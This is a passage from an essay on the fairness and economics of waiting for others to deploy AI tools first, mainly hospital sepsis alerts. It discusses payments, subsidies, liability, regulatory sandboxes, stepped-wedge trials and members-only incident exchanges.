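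A deliberate second mover is less innocent than the owner of the driveway, because it planned to benefit from whatever happened elsewhere. But it usually didn't cause the harm or want it. The party that caused the harm should pay first, and a follower has a duty to pay, if at all, only when that party can't or won't. Also, nobody can hand back knowledge as they could a driveway or stolen money. A city that refused to learn from Herzberg's death would endanger its own pedestrians without helping her family.

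Often nobody can identify the victims. A hospital, for example, rarely knows which patients would have lived with a better alert. Chan and Harris offer a way around this in their discussion of rescue. A rescued swimmer needn't save the rescuer in return, but should be ready to help the next person in trouble. A follower that has learned from earlier patients could similarly meet its obligation by protecting later ones, most directly by reporting the faults it finds.

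### A hospital's duty to its own patients

The best defence of waiting is that a hospital has a special duty to its patients and must not expose them to a doubtful tool so that strangers can learn from the result. Medical ethics strongly supports this defence. The 2000 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's rules for research on people, put the well-being of research subjects ahead of the interests of science and society.

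Harris objected that everyone has a claim to equal consideration and nobody to overriding consideration. He argued that the people who would benefit from research are vulnerable too, so the choice isn't between vulnerable individuals and an abstract society. This is a fair point about how a government should design a health system, but it is less convincing when applied to a doctor or hospital whose patients have trusted them to act on their behalf.

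But this defence works only when early use is likely to be worse for the hospital's own patients than waiting. Delay in treating sepsis can kill, so a hospital with a promising alert and poor existing care might have a duty to its patients to adopt it early. Where experts honestly disagree about which option is better, medical ethicists generally allow doctors to enrol consenting patients in a trial, following Benjamin Freedman's 1987 argument. In those cases, a hospital can help others learn without sacrificing its own patients.

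A hospital can also test an alert silently, without affecting anyone's treatment, though it won't learn how nurses would respond to the warnings. Its duty to patients is a reason to keep the test's costs from reducing care, but not to refuse the test.

A hospital may defend waiting to use an AI system by arguing that it has a duty to protect its patients from early use, because the risks outweigh the likely benefits. If that was true for patients everywhere, the hospital that went first broke the same duty to its own patients, and the hospital that waited has benefited from that. The second hospital can avoid this conclusion only if the first hospital's patients had more to gain, faced less risk or agreed to take part. Sometimes one of these conditions holds, but a hospital that waits should check whether any of them does.

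### A competing firm, a hospital and a rich state

A firm that waits for a competitor to try an AI system first normally owes that competitor nothing. The competitor was trying to win customers, not running a joint scheme, and its rivals are free to learn from its mistakes as they learn from its prices. But a firm that joins an exchange of incident reports, reads the others' reports and withholds its own is free-riding unfairly, because the exchange exists to produce that information and depends on its members' contributions. A firm that encourages a partner to test a dangerous system on the public so that it can watch does something worse than free-riding, because it shares responsibility for the harm.

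A hospital can fairly wait, even for years, if it reasonably thinks waiting is better for its patients. It acts unfairly if it regularly uses other hospitals' published evaluations but never shares its own findings, even though it has the resources to. This criticism applies most clearly to a large academic hospital with researchers on its staff. For a rural hospital with no spare analyst, a short report to the vendor and to a patient safety organisation may be a fair contribution.

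Rich states are harder to judge. A government has a special duty to its own citizens, much as a hospital has to its patients, and it does Arizona no wrong by studying what happened there. Arizona's elected governor invited the tests, although Herzberg never did. But a rich state can usually afford more monitoring and better care for people who are harmed than a poor one. If it waits while companies test AI in countries with weak rules, the risk falls on people who are less able to refuse it or recover from harm. The state does a more serious wrong than merely using the resulting evidence if it ignores tests run by its own companies, or if the people who bore the risk never get the finished product.

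Such a state owes more than a hospital does because it can do more. It can require its companies to meet the same safety standards abroad as at home, publish what its regulators learn, and help poorer countries monitor the systems they use. Britain could give something back for what it has learned from American cities and hospitals by publishing the results of its own trials of driverless cars and medical AI in a form other countries can use.

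### Information or early adoption

In all three cases, followers have a stronger duty to share information than to adopt early. Sharing puts few people at risk, and everyone could do it without making others worse off. Early adoption puts people at risk who may not have agreed to it, and it adds little once another organisation has started.

A follower's report can be useful even after the pioneer's, because an alert such as Epic's performs differently from one hospital to the next. If the fiftieth hospital to report has patients unlike those in earlier studies, its results could still help the fifty-first. A late report would be worth little for a tool that worked the same everywhere, since the pioneer would already have answered the main question.

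A more serious difficulty is that a duty to share information can't end a waiting game, because hospitals have nothing to report until one of them uses the tool. Reliable reports may even make waiting more attractive, as in the two-hospital example. Fairness doesn't settle which hospital should go first, so the hospitals would have to agree on turns, or someone would have to pay the one that starts. If they agreed on turns, a hospital that used the others' results and then refused its own turn without good reason would be treating them unfairly, as the fare-dodger treats the other passengers.

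## Arrangements that share the cost of going first

In the two-hospital example, the hospital that goes first ends up with 2.0 and the one that waits with 4.5. If the second pays the first 1.25, each has 3.25. Each follower pays less in a larger group. With N hospitals, each follower would have to pay the first 2.5/N to make everyone equal. In a group of ten, the nine followers would pay 0.25 each, and all ten hospitals would end up with 4.25.

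Even with a payment agreed, the hospitals still have to decide who goes first. If they agree only that whichever waits will pay, and then choose without talking, each deploys with probability 0.72. That still leaves an 8 percent chance that neither starts and a 52 percent chance that both do. But since the payment makes the two roles equally good, they can toss a coin instead. They have to sign the agreement before anyone deploys, because a hospital that already has the results has no reason to pay for them.

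A public subsidy of 2.5 raises the first deployer's payoff to 4.5, the same as the payoff from waiting. Taxpayers then bear the cost, which is sensible when there are hundreds of followers and nobody can bill them all. The government should offer the subsidy to only one hospital. If any early deployer could claim it, both hospitals might, and the government would spend 5.0 for no more knowledge than one deployment produces.

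### When outsiders bear the harm

Subsidizing first movers or charging followers doesn't help if deployers already move too early. Both hospitals did so in the earlier example, where patients bore 10 of the 15 in losses from a bad tool and were not compensated. A subsidy would reward the hospitals for what they would do anyway, and a charge on followers would make waiting even less attractive.

Liability works better here. If each hospital must compensate its patients in full, the waiting game returns, but the payment of 1.25 can then solve it. Liability is less effective when patients can't prove the tool harmed them or the deployer can't afford to pay.

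A regulator can also limit how many hospitals deploy early. If it allows only one in the first year, the expected harm to outsiders falls from 10 to 5, and the total for everyone rises from 4.0 to 6.5, the best possible. The first hospital's patients still bear that expected harm of 5, so there is still a case for compensation.

When approving some drugs, the FDA has limited their early use by restricting distribution to one medical specialty, or by requiring patients to have regular tests or join a registry, according to the National Academies' *Regulatory Authorities for Drug Safety* (2006). It imposed such conditions on thalidomide and the acne drug isotretinoin, both of which cause birth defects. In 2006, the FDA found it much harder to add conditions once a drug was on sale, because it usually needed the manufacturer's cooperation. Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in 2007.

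### Exclusivity in return for data

US paediatric exclusivity rewards a company for research without restricting who can use the results. Since 1997, a company that completes FDA-requested studies of its drug in children can get six more months of protection from generic competitors, even if the studies show that the drug doesn't work in children. The findings go to the regulator and onto the drug's label.

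The scheme produced many studies at a high price. Jennifer Li and colleagues examined nine drugs in 2007 and found that typically the studies cost about $12 million and the extra six months brought in $134 million after costs. One company lost about $9 million and another gained $508 million. Patients and insurers paid for this because cheaper generics were delayed. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues found that only 45 percent of the 253 studies companies submitted between 1998 and 2004 had appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

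The reward also depends on a drug's total sales rather than on how much children need the information. The scheme gave companies no reason to study drugs whose patents had expired, so a 2002 law set up a separate, publicly funded process for studying them.

An AI developer often has no comparable monopoly to extend. A health service could instead promise to buy from one developer for a year if the developer publishes results from every site. But a better product might appear during that year, and the first hospitals would get nothing unless their contracts gave them a discount.

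### Paying for use only if someone collects evidence

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, sometimes pays for a promising treatment only if patients take part in an approved study. It calls this coverage with evidence development. Taxpayers pay most of the cost, and doctors everywhere can use the results.

An early model for the policy was Medicare's handling of an operation that removes damaged lung tissue from people with emphysema. Surgeons adopted the operation quickly in the 1990s without good evidence. Medicare stopped paying for it, then agreed to pay for patients in a randomised trial, which enrolled 1,218 people. By 2003 the trial had shown that the operation did not lengthen life on average. It helped some patients, but it was so dangerous for one group that the researchers stopped enrolling them early.

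Medicare learned less from implanted defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms. From 2005 to 2018, it required hospitals to enter certain patients in a registry. The registry gathered many records, but only on people who had received the device, so it couldn't show how they would have fared without it. A registry of hospitals that use a sepsis alert would have the same weakness.

The payer also needs to be able to stop paying. According to the National Academies, 65 percent of the studies drug companies had promised to do after approval were still pending in 2005, and companies had failed to submit 47 percent of the progress reports due. The FDA had little leverage because the drugs were already on sale, but Medicare has more because it pays for each patient.

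So far, Medicare has not used this leverage much for AI. In 2020 it began paying hospitals up to $1,040 extra per patient for using Viz.ai's stroke-detection software, but it didn't require them to report outcomes in return. Such a requirement might leave patients who live far from a participating hospital without access to the software.

### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relief from certain rules. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016. More than fifty countries have since introduced sandboxes for finance.

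The best evidence that regulatory sandboxes help companies comes from Britain. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) used differences in when firms entered the British sandbox to estimate its effect. Firms raised 15 percent more capital after entering, and their chance of raising any rose by 50 percent. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding* adds that the effect was strongest for smaller and younger firms. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) found signs of benefits beyond the participating firms.

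None of these results shows that customers were safer or that other firms learned from the tests. Investors may simply have treated admission as a seal of approval. The Mercatus Center's *The Sandbox Paradox* warns that sandboxes can mislead investors and consumers in this way, and that regulators may favour particular companies.

The EU AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox or join an existing one. Public funds would pay for most of the work. The European Commission's draft rules made participation free for small firms and allowed authorities to recover costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation on Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes*.

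The Act's sandbox rules suit cases where a test could harm outsiders, because they give companies relief from fines without shifting the cost of injuries to the people harmed. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, which includes the 2026 amendments, participants remain liable for damage to third parties. They avoid fines under the Act if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. The authority can suspend a test if a serious risk can't be reduced.

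The rules are weaker on sharing what participants learn. The authority writes an exit report on each project, but can publish it only if the company agrees. The public is entitled to an annual report on incidents and lessons, or an abstract of one, which may be too general for a hospital deciding whether to buy a particular tool. The sandboxes are also for developers, so a hospital that wants to try someone else's product has no obvious way to join.

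Most of these sandboxes don't exist yet. In an August 2025 count cited by Marcelin, only Spain had one running, and 16 member states had not announced any plans. Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems, and its AI agency used the experience to publish guidelines that December, so later applicants have already gained something from the first group. In May 2026, just one of the 27 countries had a working sandbox, possibly still Spain, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).

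That month, the EU amended the Act and moved the deadline for sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, shows that the proposed postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 has also become law. Developers therefore have less reason to seek early advice on complying with those rules. Marcelin notes that companies may also choose the most lenient sandbox once there are more of them.

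On December 4, 2026, EU governments agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in all industries. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the principles cover participants' liability, stopping harmful experiments, and collecting and analysing results. They are a recommendation, so governments can ignore them.

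### Shared evaluation bodies

Hospitals could pay a joint body to test tools for them. In the ten-hospital example, an annual fee of 0.25 per hospital would cover the first-year loss of 2.5. The body could also choose which hospital goes first.

Existing organizations do only part of this job. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a US non-profit launched in 2023 with $50 million from a charitable foundation, reviews the evidence on digital health products and publishes its conclusions. In 2025 it reported that AI note-taking tools seemed to reduce burnout among clinicians but had unclear financial benefits. The institute relies on health systems that have already bought the tools, so it makes their experience more useful to followers but doesn't pay anyone to go first.

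England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments, has more influence over early use. In 2023 it advised hospitals to limit the use of AI on chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer to research until there was more evidence.

Such a body can fail because hospitals can read its public reports without paying, so it may lose its fees unless a government or insurer requires them. Vendors would willingly fund it instead, but they have an interest in the results. The body would also have to test at several different kinds of hospital, including a small one, because tools such as Epic's sepsis alert need different settings at different hospitals.

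### Rolling out in random order

Hospitals that all intend to adopt a tool can draw lots for the order in which they adopt it. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial because a chart of who has the tool looks like a staircase. The table shows a version with four groups of hospitals.

| Group, in the order drawn | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 | Months 13–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
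| First | off | on | on | on | on |
| Second | off | off | on | on | on |
| Third | off | off | off | on | on |
| Fourth | off | off | off | off | on |

The hospitals that are still waiting serve as a comparison group. Suppose sepsis deaths fall from 20 to 17 per 100 cases in the first group when it switches on an alert, and from 20 to 19 in the waiting groups over the same months, perhaps because flu season has ended. The alert then accounts for 2 of the 3 fewer deaths per 100 cases in the first group. The order was random, so the waiting hospitals are unlikely to differ systematically from the others.

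Analysts usually combine all these comparisons in one equation:

Y_ij = a_i + b_j + θX_ij + error.

Here Y_ij is the outcome at hospital i in period j, a_i is that hospital's usual level, and b_j is the change shared by all hospitals in that period. X_ij is 1 if the alert is on and 0 if it's off, so θ is the alert's effect. The basic equation assumes that this effect is the same from the first day. If nurses take six months to learn to respond to the alert, the estimate can be misleading. Because more hospitals have the alert as time passes, analysts can easily confuse its effect with a general trend.

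The design also shares the risk by choosing at random who goes first. In the two-hospital example, a coin toss gives each hospital 3.25 on average, the same as each gets with the payment of 1.25, but no money changes hands.

This holds only if the later hospitals can decide not to adopt. In a standard stepped-wedge trial, every group starts at its scheduled time, often before anyone has analysed the results. If the second hospital had to adopt regardless of the results, its expected payoff would be −2.25 instead of 4.5. Hospitals that want to learn from one another therefore need an independent committee that checks the results before each step and can cancel the remaining steps.

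Majid Afshar and colleagues published a trial of this kind in 2025. At clinics run by the University of Wisconsin's health system, they randomly assigned 66 practitioners to three waves, which began using an AI tool that drafts notes from conversations with patients. Over 24 weeks, the tool reduced a combined measure of exhaustion and disengagement. Professional fulfilment rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. Randomly assigning individual clinicians, as this trial did, is easier to arrange than a lottery among hospitals.

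An earlier trial did randomise hospitals. In 2021 and 2022, four stroke centres in Houston switched on software that spots blocked brain arteries and alerts the treatment team. Among the 243 patients studied, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure to remove the clot fell by about 11 minutes. The trial found no difference in length of hospital stay.

Sites may not be ready when their turn comes. A Brazilian trial of LuAna, a publicly developed tool that helps general practitioners read chest X-rays, planned to include 13 centres. In November 2025, two months before data collection began, only three were ready to enrol patients, according to *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*. The researchers had chosen a design in which centres join in separate batches, which should make such delays less damaging. They expect results by January 2027.

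A stepped wedge is easiest to justify when the tool looks promising and installers can't be everywhere at once, since some patients would have to wait anyway. If a hospital could start using the tool immediately, its patients may reasonably ask why a lottery should delay it. Hospitals can also randomise over time. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* describes a trial that randomly assigned weekdays to either AI sorting of chest X-rays or routine care. Each hospital then provides its own comparison, but staff have to keep switching between two ways of working.

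### Steering early users by withholding results

A planner with no money to offer can still get some people to test a new option by controlling what they know. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, worked out the best way to do this. Their numerical example can be restated for hospitals choosing in turn between two alerts. The established alert is worth between −1 and 5, with every value equally likely, so it averages 2. The new one is worth between −5 and 5 and averages 0. Using an alert once reveals its value, which does not change. Each hospital wants the best result for itself, and only the planner sees the others' results.

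If the planner published everything, the first hospital would use the established alert. The second would try the new one only if the established alert turned out to be worth less than 0, which has a one in six chance of happening. Otherwise no hospital would ever try the new alert, although it might be much better.

Now suppose the planner tells the second hospital only which alert to use, and recommends the new one whenever the established alert is worth less than 1. A hospital that gets this recommendation knows that the established alert is worth between −1 and 1, or 0 on average. That is no better than the new alert, so the hospital has no reason to reject the advice. The chance that the new alert is tested doubles to one in three.

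The third hospital can't tell why the planner is recommending the new alert. The second hospital may have tested it and found it better, or the planner may be asking the third to test it. Averaged over all cases, the third hospital gains 0.42 from the first possibility and loses (i² − 1)/12 from the second, where i is the highest value of the established alert at which the planner would ask it to run the test. The gain and the loss are equal when i is 2.46. Later hospitals accept more risk, because it's increasingly likely that somebody has already run the test.

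| Hospital | Tests the new alert if the established one is worth | Chance that someone has tested it by then |
|---|---|---|
| Second | less than 1 | 33% |
| Third | 1 to 2.46 | 58% |
| Fourth | 2.46 to 3.57 | 76% |
| Fifth | 3.57 to 4.45 | 91% |
| Sixth | more than 4.45 | 100% |

These limits follow from the paper's general formula, but in its worked example the third hospital's limit is 3.23 and the fourth covers the rest, apparently because of an error in one probability. With either set of limits, only a few early hospitals run a test, however many come later, so the average loss per hospital shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

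One of the founders of the navigation app Waze admitted that the app sometimes sends drivers down a road because it has no information about that road. *Optimal Design for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2015) found that a recommender should overpraise a new product to only a few people just after release, then to gradually more, and stop once the product looks poor enough.

This method wouldn't stop hospitals from waiting for one another to go first. In the model, each hospital chooses once, when its turn comes, and Kremer and colleagues note that free-riding therefore doesn't arise. But a real hospital could ignore the recommendation for a year and then ask again.

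The policy also raises an ethical problem, even though the users in the model know the policy and do as well as they can by following it. Suppose the planner knows that the established alert is worth 3 and sends the fourth hospital to the new one, which it expects to be worth 0. The planner is withholding a fact that would change the hospital's decision. A driver treated this way may lose ten minutes in traffic, but patients could die, and they can't give informed consent to a test if someone is hiding the evidence against it.

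Openness can also discourage people from using an option. Kremer and colleagues describe an Israeli court order that made the government disclose the outcomes of children's liver transplants at public hospitals. The differences were far from statistically significant, but parents took their children abroad and the operations virtually stopped in Israel. Still, a planner for hospitals can ask for volunteers and pay them. Kremer and colleagues find that a planner with some money should spend all of it on persuading the second user, who is the first who might test the new option. This is similar to subsidizing the first deployer, and if the subsidy is large enough, no secrecy is needed.

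### Reports only for those who report

An exchange can also refuse to show its reports to organisations that contribute none. Suppose ten hospitals use the same alert. Writing a report takes a hospital one unit of effort, and reading each of the others' reports is worth half a unit to it. If anyone can read the reports, each hospital does best by writing nothing, so there are none to read. If only contributors can read them, a hospital that stays silent while the other nine report saves 1 unit but loses 4.5, so it does better by reporting. The exchange needs a core of members to start, because joining isn't worthwhile until at least three others are reporting.

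British lenders run such a scheme for customers' repayment records. A lender that shares data through a credit reference agency can see the same kind of data from other lenders. The lenders compete for customers, but each gains more from spotting bad borrowers than it loses by helping its rivals do so.

Repayment records are easy to check, but a hospital could file a vague report just to keep its access, so the exchange would need a standard form and occasional audits. The rule also excludes deliberate second movers, which have nothing to report until they deploy. An exchange could admit them if they promise to report within a year of starting, or to take a turn going first with another tool.

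Withholding knowledge that costs nothing to share is wasteful, and here it could lead to injuries among patients whose hospital did not file a form. The exchange should therefore share warnings about urgent hazards with everyone and reserve the details of settings, staffing and costs for members.

### Matching the arrangement to the organisation

Competing firms are the best candidates for a members-only exchange. A bank that deploys an AI assistant early already hopes to win customers, so a public subsidy would mostly add to its profit. Where customers bear the harm, the bank should be liable for it, and its early deployment should perhaps be limited in scale. An exchange lets rivals avoid repeating the bank's mistakes, provided they contribute as well.

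Hospitals can go further, because most don't compete with the hospitals they would learn from. A shared evaluation body could draw lots among willing hospitals to set the order, compensate the first group, and let an independent committee stop the rollout. A public insurer is the natural funder, since it pays for patients at both the hospitals that start and those that wait. Small hospitals could join late in the order and contribute a short report instead of a fee.

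Within its own borders, a state can combine a sandbox with liability and require participants to publish their results as a condition of entry. Between states, there is usually no authority that can make followers pay, though the sums might be small. In the earlier example of states deciding whether to adopt AI that has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, the first to adopt gets 0.43 and each follower gets 0.63. With ten states, the difference would disappear if each of the nine followers paid the first 0.02. States that won't send money could take turns going first with different systems, as long as each publishes what it finds. When the first state is poor, the followers' contributions should be used for monitoring the system and treating the people it harms before anything else.
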